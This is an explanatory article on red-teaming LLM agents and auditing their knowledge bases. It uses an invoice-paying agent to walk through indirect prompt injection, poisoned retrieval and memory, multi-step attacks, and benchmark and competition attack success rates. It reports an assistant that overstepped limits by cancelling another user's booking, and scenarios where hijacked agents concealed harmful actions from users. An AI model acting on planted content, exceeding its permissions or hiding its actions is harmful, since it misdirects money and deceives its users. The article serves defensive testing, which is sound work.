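# Red-teaming LLM agents and auditing the knowledge they rely on

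## Agents, retrieval and memory

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a task by calling tools and acting on their results. The model only produces text. When that text names a tool, such as a search engine or a payment system, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Much of the information an agent needs is not in the model, so the agent has to look it up in company documents, on the web or in notes from earlier sessions.

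Security researchers red-team LLM agents, which means attacking them, with permission, to find out how they fail. They also audit the material that agents look up by checking it systematically against a stated standard. Both practices address the risk that an agent will act on a false or malicious entry, since in many systems nobody has checked the entries.

### One invoice, from request to note

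One example is an agent that pays a firm's invoices. It can look up suppliers in the company's knowledge base and order bank transfers, and it keeps notes from past sessions. An employee forwards an invoice for 1,840 euros from Norling Paper and asks the agent to pay it. The developer has given the agent standing instructions to pay only known suppliers, to take the account number from the supplier's page and never from the invoice, and to ask a person about anything above 5,000 euros.

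The agent first needs to find Norling's page among several thousand others. Many agents search by meaning, using a separate model to turn the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The software has already made an embedding of every stored page. It measures how close each page is to the request and retrieves the k closest, where k is a small number chosen by the developer. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the lists' geometric lengths. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

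Suppose each embedding has only two numbers: (3, 4) for the request, (4, 3) for Norling's page, (0, 5) for the page of payment rules and (4, −3) for the canteen menu. All four have length 5. The similarities to the request are 24/25 = 0.96 for Norling's page, 20/25 = 0.8 for the payment rules and 0 for the menu. If the developer has set the number of texts to retrieve at two, the agent gets Norling's page and the payment rules. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same, and it doesn't depend on who wrote a page or whether the page is true. A copy of Norling's page with one wrong digit in the account number would score about as well as the original.

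Fetching the stored texts most similar to a request and giving them to the model along with the request goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) have a compact notation for it. The store D is a set of key-value pairs (k_1, v_1), (k_2, v_2) and so on. The search compares the request, or query, q with the keys, and each key brings its value along. In the agents that they studied, a key is an earlier request and its value is the solution to that request; for a supplier page, the key can be the text of the page and the value the page itself. E_K(q, D) is the set of the K pairs whose keys are most similar to q. (Capital K is the number of pairs, small k a key.) The model then determines an action a from the query and the retrieved pairs together:

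a = LLM(q, E_K(q, D))

The security problem is that someone who can write to *D* can change *a* without altering the model or the request.

To pay the invoice, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names the payment tool and gives it an account number, an amount and a reference. The software executes the call, adds the bank's reply to the conversation as a new message and runs the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes this loop and warns that some tool calls have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse. A bank transfer to a stranger is one example.

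Once Norling has its money, the agent's software writes a note for next time, perhaps that Norling invoices monthly and that the payment went through without queries. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the write as

M_t = U(M_{t-1}, session t)

Here M_t is the state of the memory after session t, and U is the procedure the memory system uses to produce M_t from M_{t-1} and the record of session t. M_0 is the empty set. At the start of session t, the agent searches M_{t-1}, and the software places the results before the new request. M_{t-1} therefore serves as D in this search.

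U can be elaborate. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes Mem0, which calls a language model twice. The first call extracts facts that seem worth keeping from each pair of messages. The second compares each extracted fact with similar ones already in the store and chooses whether to add, update or delete. An update overwrites the old value and keeps no history. If the agent's note on Norling's account number changes in March, nobody can find out in June what it used to be, or which message changed it. Later searches also can't find anything the first call left out.

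The two kinds of store discussed so far differ in who writes them. A knowledge base is a collection of documents or records that an agent searches but did not write, such as the supplier pages. A memory store holds records of past sessions that the agent, or the software around it, writes and later retrieves. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) adds that memory affects behavior through retrieval, without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. This helps auditors, who can open a memory store and read its entries but can't read a model's weights that way.

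### One stream of text

By the time the model produces the payment call, the software has joined text by several authors end to end in the model's input: the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, the supplier page, some old notes and the invoice, which an outsider wrote. OpenAI (2025) published the exact format for its gpt-oss models. Each message begins with a special marker and a role (system, developer, user, assistant or the name of a tool), followed by the content and a closing marker. In one example from OpenAI's guide, a weather tool returns a temperature, and the software writes the result into the same sequence, directly after the model's call. The model receives the whole sequence as tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and predicts the next token.

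The application sets the role labels, so the author of a web page cannot simply label its text as a user message. Developers also train models to respect the labels. OpenAI ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, and gives tool outputs and quoted text "No Authority" unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. Similarly, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool results as information, and weigh them in light of what the people it works for have asked.

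But a model learns these rules, and nothing in its construction enforces them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. Attackers used to enter commands in SQL, the language of database queries, into the fields of web forms. Programmers stopped them with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the contents of a field as a command. No such guarantee exists for a language model, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes a similar weakness in the old telephone network. Voices and control signals shared a line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. A new standard in the 1980s fixed this by moving the signals to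 a separate channel, which language models don't have. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label.

This makes indirect prompt injection possible. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for an attack in which a third party plants instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from someone entitled to give them. Some authors call it agent hijacking. It differs from a jailbreak, in which a user's prompt gets a model to break its own rules, because the user is usually the victim and the attacker may never have had access to the system. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in his CV that tells the recruiter's model to approve him. The applicant has no say in who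 gets an interview, so he uses the model's influence over that decision. An attacker could do more through the invoice agent, since it can move money.

### An instruction, a false fact, an example

Planted commands have had most of the attention, but retrieved content can mislead an agent in other ways. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind taxonomy by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, has separate entries for hidden commands, fabricated statements in the collections that agents search, and corrupted demonstrations. All three could turn up in the invoice agent's knowledge base.

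A planted instruction would be a sentence on Norling's page telling the agent to do something the employee never asked for, such as sending a copy of every invoice to an outside address. A careful reader can often spot it because commands do not belong on such a page, and a model that perfectly followed OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules would ignore it.

With a planted false fact, the page gives the wrong bank account number and contains no command to detect. The developer told the agent to take the account number from this page, and it does. Obeying the role labels perfectly would not help, because the rules require the agent to treat the page as information, and it already does. Only a comparison with another source, such as a phone call to Norling, would reveal the error.

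A planted example works through imitation. Agents often retrieve records of how someone handled similar cases, because a model that sees a few worked cases tends to continue in the same way. Chen and colleagues describe such a store, with earlier requests as keys and their solutions as values. Suppose somebody adds a record in which an invoice for 9,000 euros arrived and the agent paid it at once without asking anyone. The agent may do the same the next time a large invoice comes in, even though the record contains no instruction and need not contain a false statement about Norling.

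The boundaries are not always sharp, particularly when an agent has memory. Yang and colleagues describe an email that tells the agent to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address and falsely presents this as the user's preference. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the instruction as an apparent fact about the user and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

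### Who can write to what

How worrying all this is for a given agent depends a good deal on who can write to the places where it looks.

Any employee with a login can usually edit a company wiki, and contractors often can too, so an attacker who steals one of their passwords can also edit it. OpenAI's Model Spec gives an example in which a user tells the assistant to follow the new security procedures on an internal wiki page, but an attacker has added instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The case is difficult because the user did delegate authority to the page. OpenAI wants the assistant to point out the suspicious instructions and ask for confirmation before it changes anything.

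The owner of a public web page controls it, but visitors may add comments and reviews, and almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. An attacker can also publish a page and, as Greshake and colleagues note, use ordinary search engine optimization to get it in front of the agent. The publisher of a third-party dataset, such as a purchased supplier directory, can change its contents, as can the publisher's contributors and whoever hosts the copy the agent searches, and the firm using the dataset has probably never met any of them.

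Outsiders may be able to influence even an agent's own memory, which looks like the safest of these places because only the agent and its software write there. The input to U is the record of a whole session, including what the tools returned, so anyone who wrote something the agent read has a chance of getting a line into its memory. Norling Paper, for example, has no login at the firm, but it could do this through the invoices it sends.

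In July 2024, Chen and colleagues presented AgentPoison, an attack that plants a few entries in an agent's store and uses a trigger phrase to make the agent retrieve them. They wrote that agents rely on "unverified knowledge bases", which puts the agents' safety and trustworthiness in doubt. "Unverified" is best read as meaning that nobody has checked the content's author, history or correctness for the purpose it now serves. For example, the firm's office manager may have confirmed Norling's postal address last winter to send a calendar, but that check did not cover the account number on the same page, which is needed to pay invoices.

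In the two years since, agents have spread mainly among large companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 percent of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organizations were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent.

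## What red-teaming an agent means

Red-teaming an agent means attacking it, with its owner's permission and under a stated threat model, to find ways to make it do things its owner has forbidden or would forbid. The threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can see and can write to. The target is the whole working system, including the model, the software that runs its tool calls, the permissions of those tools and the data stores the agent reads. Others must be able to reproduce a finding, so the red team records the starting state, the attacker's inputs, the agent's actions and the final state.

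Official definitions are looser. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which would cover almost any demanding test. Its older entry for organizations, *red team exercise*, fits agents better. It describes a simulated attempt by an adversary to compromise an organization's missions or business processes, and an agent can carry out such a process, for example by paying suppliers.

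### Jailbreak tests, benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A jailbreak test sends a model prompts from an imagined hostile user and grades the replies, which are usually text. Someone who never talks to an agent, such as a supplier, can also attack it, and the harm comes from the agent's actions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases that lets people compare agents. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that agent benchmarks such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent often use fixed or hand-designed templates for the planted instructions. A developer can tune an agent until it passes a fixed set without making it much safer against an attacker who rewords those instructions. A red team rewrites its attack after each failure, as a real attacker would.

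The border with penetration testing is less clear. NIST defines *penetration testing* as testing in which assessors try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features. Both penetration testers and a red team would report a payment service that accepts calls without a password. But suppose a contractor with a valid login changes the account number on Norling Paper's page. He has defeated no security feature, because he is allowed to edit the page and the agent is allowed to read it and to pay. A penetration tester could report that the security features worked, even though the agent paid the wrong account.

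Under NIST's definition, an audit should be systematic, independent and documented. An auditor of the supplier pages would compare the account number on every page, or on a proper sample of pages, with the bank's confirmation. A red team needs to find only one page through which an attack works. If it finds none, we learn little about the pages it didn't try. A successful attack on a test copy also doesn't show whether somebody has already tampered with the real pages.

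### Who attacks, and what counts as success

An agent red team should also test for jailbreaks, such as an employee persuading the agent to pay a 9,000-euro invoice by claiming that the finance director has already approved it. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the direct threat model, in which the user is the attacker. In their indirect threat model, the attacker is a third party, as in indirect prompt injection.

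A jailbreak test can stop once the model agrees to make a payment, but an agent test also checks whether the money left the account. The payment may not go through, for example because the payment tool rejects anything above 5,000 euros without a second person's approval. A refusal can also mislead a tester who grades only the final message. Chen and colleagues often saw agents built on OpenAI's and Google's frameworks carry out a harmful tool call and then refuse, perhaps because these frameworks favor issuing several calls in a batch.

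Sometimes each step of an attack looks like ordinary office work. In one of their cases, an attacker uses an email to add an item to the user's to-do list, asking for a change of emergency contact. A Slack message adds another item, to send a deposit to the emergency contact, and a calendar note asks the agent to work through the list. An agent that does so sends money to the attacker. A filter that judged one message at a time could let all three through. In the group's wider tests, attackers also did better when they tampered with more than one place. Against GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's framework, tampered tool descriptions succeeded in 50.1 percent of tasks, and tampered tool descriptions together with planted content succeeded in 65.6 percent.

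An agent that does harm when nobody has attacked it is harder to fit into the definition. The law firm ZwillGen, which tests agents for clients, describes an example in *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026). An Australian gym member asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant found a way to book beyond the permitted window. It also tried a cancellation function on another member's waiting-list place, which moved its own user up by one. This is hard to call a successful attack, but ZwillGen deliberately sets up such situations by giving an agent an objective, blocking the obvious route and watching whether it asks, stops or finds another way. A red team should report these faults but count them separately, because otherwise its attack success rate will include mistakes that no attacker caused.

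### An exercise for the invoice agent

Suppose the firm wants to know whether an outsider could get its agent to pay the wrong account. The team first writes down the threat model. The attacker wants money in an account he controls. He knows that an agent handles the invoices and can guess some of its rules, but he can't log in, read the knowledge base or see the agent's reasoning. He can only submit invoices, but he can send as many as he likes. The contractor with a login needs a separate threat model.

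The attacker's goal has to be specific enough to check, such as "a transfer of any size to an account that is not on the finance department's list" rather than "misuse the payment tool."

Next the team builds a sandbox, a closed copy of the system where testing can't damage anything real. The sandbox keeps the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, but connects them to an imitation bank and a knowledge base of invented suppliers. *AgentRedBench* (2026), which covers agents connected to commercial online services, also runs every attack on mock data. Before testing, ZwillGen also agrees on test accounts, data boundaries, prohibited actions, conditions for stopping and a procedure for urgent findings. It then maps what the agent can do, which is often more than the product team intended. The invoice agent might have permission to edit supplier pages because somebody once wanted it to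 correct postal addresses. An attacker's invoice could then get the agent to change a page, and the changed page could misdirect a payment weeks later.

The threat model also determines where the team may plant false information. When testing against the contractor, the team may poison the supplier pages directly. The outsider can't write to the memory store, so a false note counts only if the agent wrote it after reading his invoice. One attempt may therefore span two sessions. In March the agent reads the invoice and saves a false note, and in April it handles an ordinary payment request. The team restores the sandbox between attempts, but not between the sessions of a single attempt.

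It also sets a budget, such as ten revisions of the attack for each goal. Without one, readers who learn that the agent withstood the attacks can't tell how hard the testers tried.

The judge can be a short program that compares each transfer in the imitation bank's ledger with the finance department's list. The team writes this rule before the first attempt so nobody is tempted to loosen it later. Chen and colleagues prefer such checks to having a language model grade the transcript, because a model can mistake a promise to pay for a payment.

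In the control run, the agent handles the same requests with nothing planted. If it pays a wrong account here, an attack didn't cause the mistake. The control run also shows whether the agent can do its job, since an agent that never pays anyone would withstand every attack.

A successful attack might start with a fake invoice announcing that Norling has changed banks. The agent updates Norling's page, and the next genuine invoice is paid to the attacker's account. The severity is high because anyone with an email address could do this, nobody reviews payments below 5,000 euros, and the bank may not be able to recall the money. A flaw that only let the same outsider read the canteen menu would rank near the bottom, however reliably it worked. ZwillGen's reports describe what a realistic attacker could achieve, who would be harmed and which controls failed, and include the prompts, tool calls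 and logs needed to reproduce each finding.

The easiest repair is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it not to change account numbers. In ZwillGen's experience, agents can reinterpret or bypass such instructions. A better repair is to remove the agent's permission to edit supplier pages and have the payment tool check every account against a list the agent can't change. The team then repeats the successful attack and runs a new round of different attacks, since the old one may now fail for a superficial reason. Finally, the team does the control run to check whether the repair has also blocked honest payments.

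### The same exercise, several thousand times

Zhaorun Chen and his colleagues built DTap to red-team agents on a large scale. The platform imitates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and copies the interfaces agents use to access them. Its test set, DTap-Bench, has 6,682 tasks: 1,998 indirect attacks, 1,878 direct attacks and 2,806 tasks with no attack. An automated red-teamer had up to ten iterations to make a stand-in agent, GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework, achieve each malicious goal. People reviewed the successful attacks and selected the best, which the group then ran unchanged against eight other agents.

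In the table, the attack success rate is the share of attack tasks in which the agent fully achieved the malicious goal. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Framework and model | Indirect attacks (%) | Direct attacks (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0 | 51.0 | 85.3 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7 | 58.8 | 80.5 |
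| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5 | 46.5 | 36.2 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 80.8 |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7 | 47.9 | 87.0 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7 | 28.9 | 86.3 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 78.5 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7 | 59.6 | 83.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B shows why the control run matters. It completed barely a third of its ordinary tasks, so its respectable-looking rate for indirect attacks is weak evidence that it resists them. According to Chen and colleagues, it went along with most attacks but often failed to finish them. They call Claude Code the most robust agent, though in their figures OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 resisted indirect attacks better. The results also depend on how the attacks were chosen. Every attack in the set had already worked on GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework, which may make that framework look worse than the others. Attacks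 tuned to each agent would probably succeed more often.

When the group gave the agents the malicious goals openly, almost all of them refused. So the agents could recognize the goals as harmful, and the attacks worked by hiding them. In the finance tasks, indirect attacks succeeded 7.1 percent of the time against Claude Code and 60.0 percent against Google's agent.

### Do red teams look at the system?

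Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (July 2025) that most AI red-teaming looks for flaws in models and neglects the systems around them. They trace the practice to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and to later military units whose job was to challenge their own side's assumptions. In their view, testing a product that already exists leaves out much of what red-teaming is for. They want "macro-level" red-teaming at seven stages, from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement, alongside "micro-level" tests of the model. For the invoice agent, a red team would ask at the first stage whether software should make payments at all, and at the last what happens to the agent's notes and passwords when the firm replaces it.

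They add six recommendations for connecting the two levels. Testers should study how components interact, combine red-teaming with ordinary testing, coordinate the disclosure of flaws, pass findings between the two levels, model threats that arise only from interaction, and watch for changes in behavior over time. They concede that this would require organizational changes and tools that don't yet exist, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems that behave differently from one run to the next.

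Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the complaint, but some later work supports it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examined Microsoft's widely used open-source tool and found it strong at sending prompts and scoring answers. PyRIT can test what a model writes about using a tool, but it can't observe the tool call or track the agent's state. When testing the invoice agent, it could record that the model agreed to a payment but miss whether the money was sent.

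Majumdar and colleagues' paper argues mostly from examples and citations that the software around a model matters. DTap offers better evidence because it reports results for GPT-5.2 in two frameworks. Moving the model from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw cut the success rate of direct attacks from 58.8 to 38.6 percent and of indirect attacks from 46.7 to 35.6 percent, a difference that a test of the model alone could not have found. The move also lowered its score on ordinary tasks by two points.

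The method in *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to red-teaming with access to the source code than to auditing, the paper's term for it, because it attacks the agent and counts only the faults it can trigger. AgentLens first draws a graph of the agent's components and the calls and data flows between them, and marks known weaknesses and existing safeguards on it. It then searches for paths from places an attacker can reach, such as an uploaded file, to dangerous operations, such as running code. For each path, a language model writes an attack and surrounds it with up to five turns of plausible work. AgentLens runs the attack against the agent with its safeguards in place, and human experts review the result.

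The group tried this on five popular coding agents, Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. Of 70 paths, 44 led to vulnerabilities that they could trigger, at an average of about 40 minutes of computing per agent. Twelve have received CVE numbers, which identify flaws in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities but don't indicate their severity. Six of the twelve are code injection, and two let an agent reach files outside its workspace. Three of the five in Roo-Code begin when the agent reads comments in retrieved code, a project's README file or a reply from an external tool server, while one of the twelve needs no planted content. A tester who only graded the model's replies could have missed many of these because, as Lv and colleagues point out, a harmless-looking reply can lead to an insecure operation when the software around the model handles it carelessly.

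In a test of what it misses, AgentLens found 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. The language model it uses found at most two without the graph.

These projects address much of the complaint about components, but they all start with a finished agent, so they don't cover whether the firm should build it. Whether that question belongs to red-teaming is debatable. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, objects to using the word for all kinds of AI testing and treats red-teaming as one phase of a broader process. That narrower usage seems more useful, because a firm that orders a "red-team exercise" ought to know what it will get. Majumdar and colleagues' early questions are still worth asking, even if they aren't called red-teaming.

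### Agents that attack agents

Skilled people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly let language models write the attacks. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, describe the usual loop as

τ_k = Exec(q, x_k), y_k = J(q, τ_k)

c_k = C(τ_k), x_{k+1} = P(x_k, c_k)

Here q is the task and x_k is the attack on try k. Running the attack gives a record τ_k of the agent's replies, tool calls and resulting state. The judge J sets y_k to 1 if the attack succeeds. If the attack fails, a critic C explains why, and a proposer P uses the criticism c_k to write the next attack. The software resets the environment, and the loop continues until an attack works or the budget runs out.

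Kang and colleagues tested whether the attacked session or a separate one should explain why an attack failed and write the next attempt. On four domains of DTap-Bench, attacks reached the malicious goal in 57.3 percent of tasks when separate sessions did both. The rate rose to 63.2 percent when the attacked session explained its own failure and a separate attacker wrote the next attempt, but fell to 46.2 percent when the attacked session did both. Part of the drop came from refusals, which rose from 13.9 to 47.8 percent of tasks, but one GPT-5.1 agent refused only 3.6 percent of the time and still produced much weaker attacks.

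A supplier who sends invoices can't query the agent's session to find out why his last invoice failed. The best configuration therefore measures what a tester with inside access can find, and an outsider with the same number of tries would probably do worse. Inside access helps a firm looking for faults to repair, as long as nobody reads 63.2 percent as an outsider's chance of success.

Much of the programming has also been automated. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present a product of their company, Dreadnode. A person describes a goal in ordinary language, and an agent picks from more than 45 attacks, runs them and writes up the results. They report that this cuts weeks of work to hours. In their case study, about 85 percent of attacks on Meta's Llama Scout succeeded, with no code written by a person. But those attacks sought harmful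 text from a model, so the case study is little evidence that the product can find a chain of agent actions that ends in a payment.

People still choose the goals and decide what counts as harm. DTap's attacks were automated, but 17 specialists designed the malicious goals and the judges by hand, and they spent about 16,000 hours on the project over 20 months. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) also favor combining automated attacks with human oversight, and they warn that success rates can vary from session to session.

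### What the red team was told to look for

Feffer, Qian and colleagues examined how much the wording of a red team's instructions affects its findings in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026). They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, breadth and whether they defined harm.

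For their experiment, they then took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. One attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and they sent every attack to five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Another model judged the replies, of which 20,812 were usable.

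The success rate here is the share of usable replies that the judge scored as harmful compliance. It was 18.3 percent when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1 percent when they named a subtype and 17.3 percent when they named a specific case. Medium-length instructions succeeded less often (14.9 percent) than short ones (18.0 percent) or long ones (19.2 percent). Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower rate (15.1 percent) than those that didn't (18.7 percent).

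The differences for level of detail are small but come from a controlled comparison. The differences for examples and definitions are larger but less certain. The five original texts differed in whether they had examples, so something else about those texts may be responsible. In the group's statistical model, the kind of harm requested mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. Those changes would raise a success rate of 17 percent to about 20 and 21 percent, respectively.

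Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't rule out harms it didn't test for, and that a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions the team was given. A team told to look for altered bank details in the invoice agent may never notice that the agent also emails invoices to strangers. The firm should therefore keep the instructions with the report, even if it has to withhold the attacks. The size of the effect for such a team is unknown, because the experiment used models in place of human red-teamers and chat models in place of agents.

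## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate (ASR) is a fraction, and two testers can attack the same agent and publish very different rates because they divide by different things. Suppose a red team sets ten goals for the invoice agent and makes 100 attempts at each. Five attempts succeed, all at the same goal, the first on the fortieth attempt. The rate per attempt is 5 out of 1,000, or 0.5 percent. The rate per behavior is 1 out of 10, or 10 percent, because a behavior (one harmful goal in one setting) counts as broken once any attempt at it works. If the team had stopped after ten attempts at each goal, it would have reported zero. If it replays 50 attacks that worked on last year's agent and two still work, it can report 4 percent.

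Researchers often put the number of tries into the name of the measure:

ASR@k = (behaviors broken within the first k attempts) / (all behaviors tested)

This rate can only rise or stay level as k grows. In the example, ASR@10 is zero and ASR@100 is 10 percent.

Feffer and colleagues measured success rates of around 17 percent per attempt. Kang and colleagues' 57.3 percent is the share of tasks broken within a limited number of attempts, and the DTap table of Chen and colleagues records how often replayed attacks worked. Comparing the three directly makes little sense. Attacks on a stored collection add further stages, because a planted entry has to come up in a search before it can do any harm. AgentPoison and MemoryDojo measure these stages separately.

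### A public competition on indirect prompt injection

The best public data for comparing these measures come from a competition run by Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 41 scenarios. The agent called tools in 18 of them, wrote code in 15, and operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard in 8. Each scenario began with a prepared conversation that ended with the agent reading outside content, one part of which the participant could write. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant writes part of a marketing email meant to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

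The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models, whose names the organizers hid. They could see how the agent responded to an attack and revise the attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. After Gray Swan removed exact duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The successes were 12.8 percent of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts instead, which gives 3.2 percent overall and counts every attempt that a participant chose not to submit as a failure.

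By that measure, the rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, in about 12,000 attempts, to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in about 19,600. The results counted 37 behaviors and left out four from a trial round. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once on 13 of the 37, or 35 percent, so its low rate does not mean it was close to safe. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37.

Averages also hide differences between kinds of work. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2 percent of attempts when it operated a screen and in 8.9 percent when it called tools. Most models did worst with tools, but Opus 4.5 did worse with screens. A firm whose agent will pay invoices through a payment tool should look up the figure for tools.

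### Two judges

In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to satisfy two judges. The tool judge was a program that checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, for example by comparing its tool call with the one the attacker wanted. The prompt judge was a language model that scored the agent's final response from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 on each. Its input didn't include the planted text. Seven scenarios used only the tool judge, and two used only the prompt judge.

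The prompt judge's criteria always included concealment. The agent's response could not reveal the planted instruction or the harmful action, and in some scenarios it also had to give the user a false explanation. Dziemian and colleagues required this because users tend to read an agent's final response and not the long log of its tool calls, so a user who sees a normal response has no reason to undo the damage.

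This makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and about 53 percent of those also passed the prompt judge, giving the published 8.5 percent. For Opus 4.5, 23.7 percent of harmful actions passed the judge, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2 percent of attempts, about four times its published rate. Whether to count the actions that didn't pass depends on the harm. If an invoice agent pays a stranger and then reports the payment, the money has still been sent, although the employee may have time to call the bank.

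### Replaying the attacks that worked

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and behavior, a total of 2,679, and ran them against every model. The attacks succeeded 2.5 percent of the time on Opus 4.5, 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, but Qwen3 VL did worse against the replayed attacks.

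An attack success rate depends heavily on which models the attacks came from, because attacks that break a robust model often work on weaker ones, but the reverse is rare. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1 percent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack good enough to beat strong safety training exploits something basic in how models follow instructions, while simpler attacks also work on weaker models. Another explanation may be that the most skilled participants wrote the attacks that broke Opus 4.5, and their attacks would have been better whatever the target.

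Either way, a low score on replayed attacks is weak evidence of safety if most of the attacks came from weaker models, as they did here. Of these attacks, 344 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus 4.5. The extreme case is Gray Swan's public set, which contains 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and did not transfer to any closed model. The developer of any of those closed models could replay all 95 and truthfully report a success rate of about zero.

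### In what sense the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because the attackers had unusual advantages. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact tool call they had to produce, information a crooked supplier does not have. The organizers also asked for filters around the models to be turned off, and ran most models without extended reasoning.

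The 0.5 percent rate may well overestimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, but a determined attacker could succeed more often. The agent had only one turn, so nobody could build up an attack over several messages. The rate is also an average that includes everyone's failed experiments, and an expert's rate could be much higher. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment, and add that even a low rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside texts a day.

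### An earlier and larger competition

Gray Swan held a bigger contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every behavior at least once.

Dividing successes by attempts gives a rate of about 3.4 percent for the earlier competition, close to the later one's 3.2 percent. But Zou and colleagues count successes per user session and report an average of 12.7 percent, with 5.7 percent for direct attacks by the user and 27.1 percent for indirect ones. The later competition covered only indirect attacks, required concealment, and used other scenarios and newer models, so comparing the two headline rates doesn't show whether there has been progress. The number of behaviors broken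 is slightly more informative, since no model in the earlier competition had a record like Opus 4.5's 24 unbroken behaviors, although participants there also had many more attempts.

The organizers also built a replay set of 4,700 attacks and used it to measure how often at least one of k tries succeeded. With one try, models failed on 20 to 60 percent of behaviors. With ten tries, most models failed on nearly all behaviors. The attacks in the set had already worked at least once, so an attacker who starts from nothing would need more tries.

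### From one attempt to two hundred

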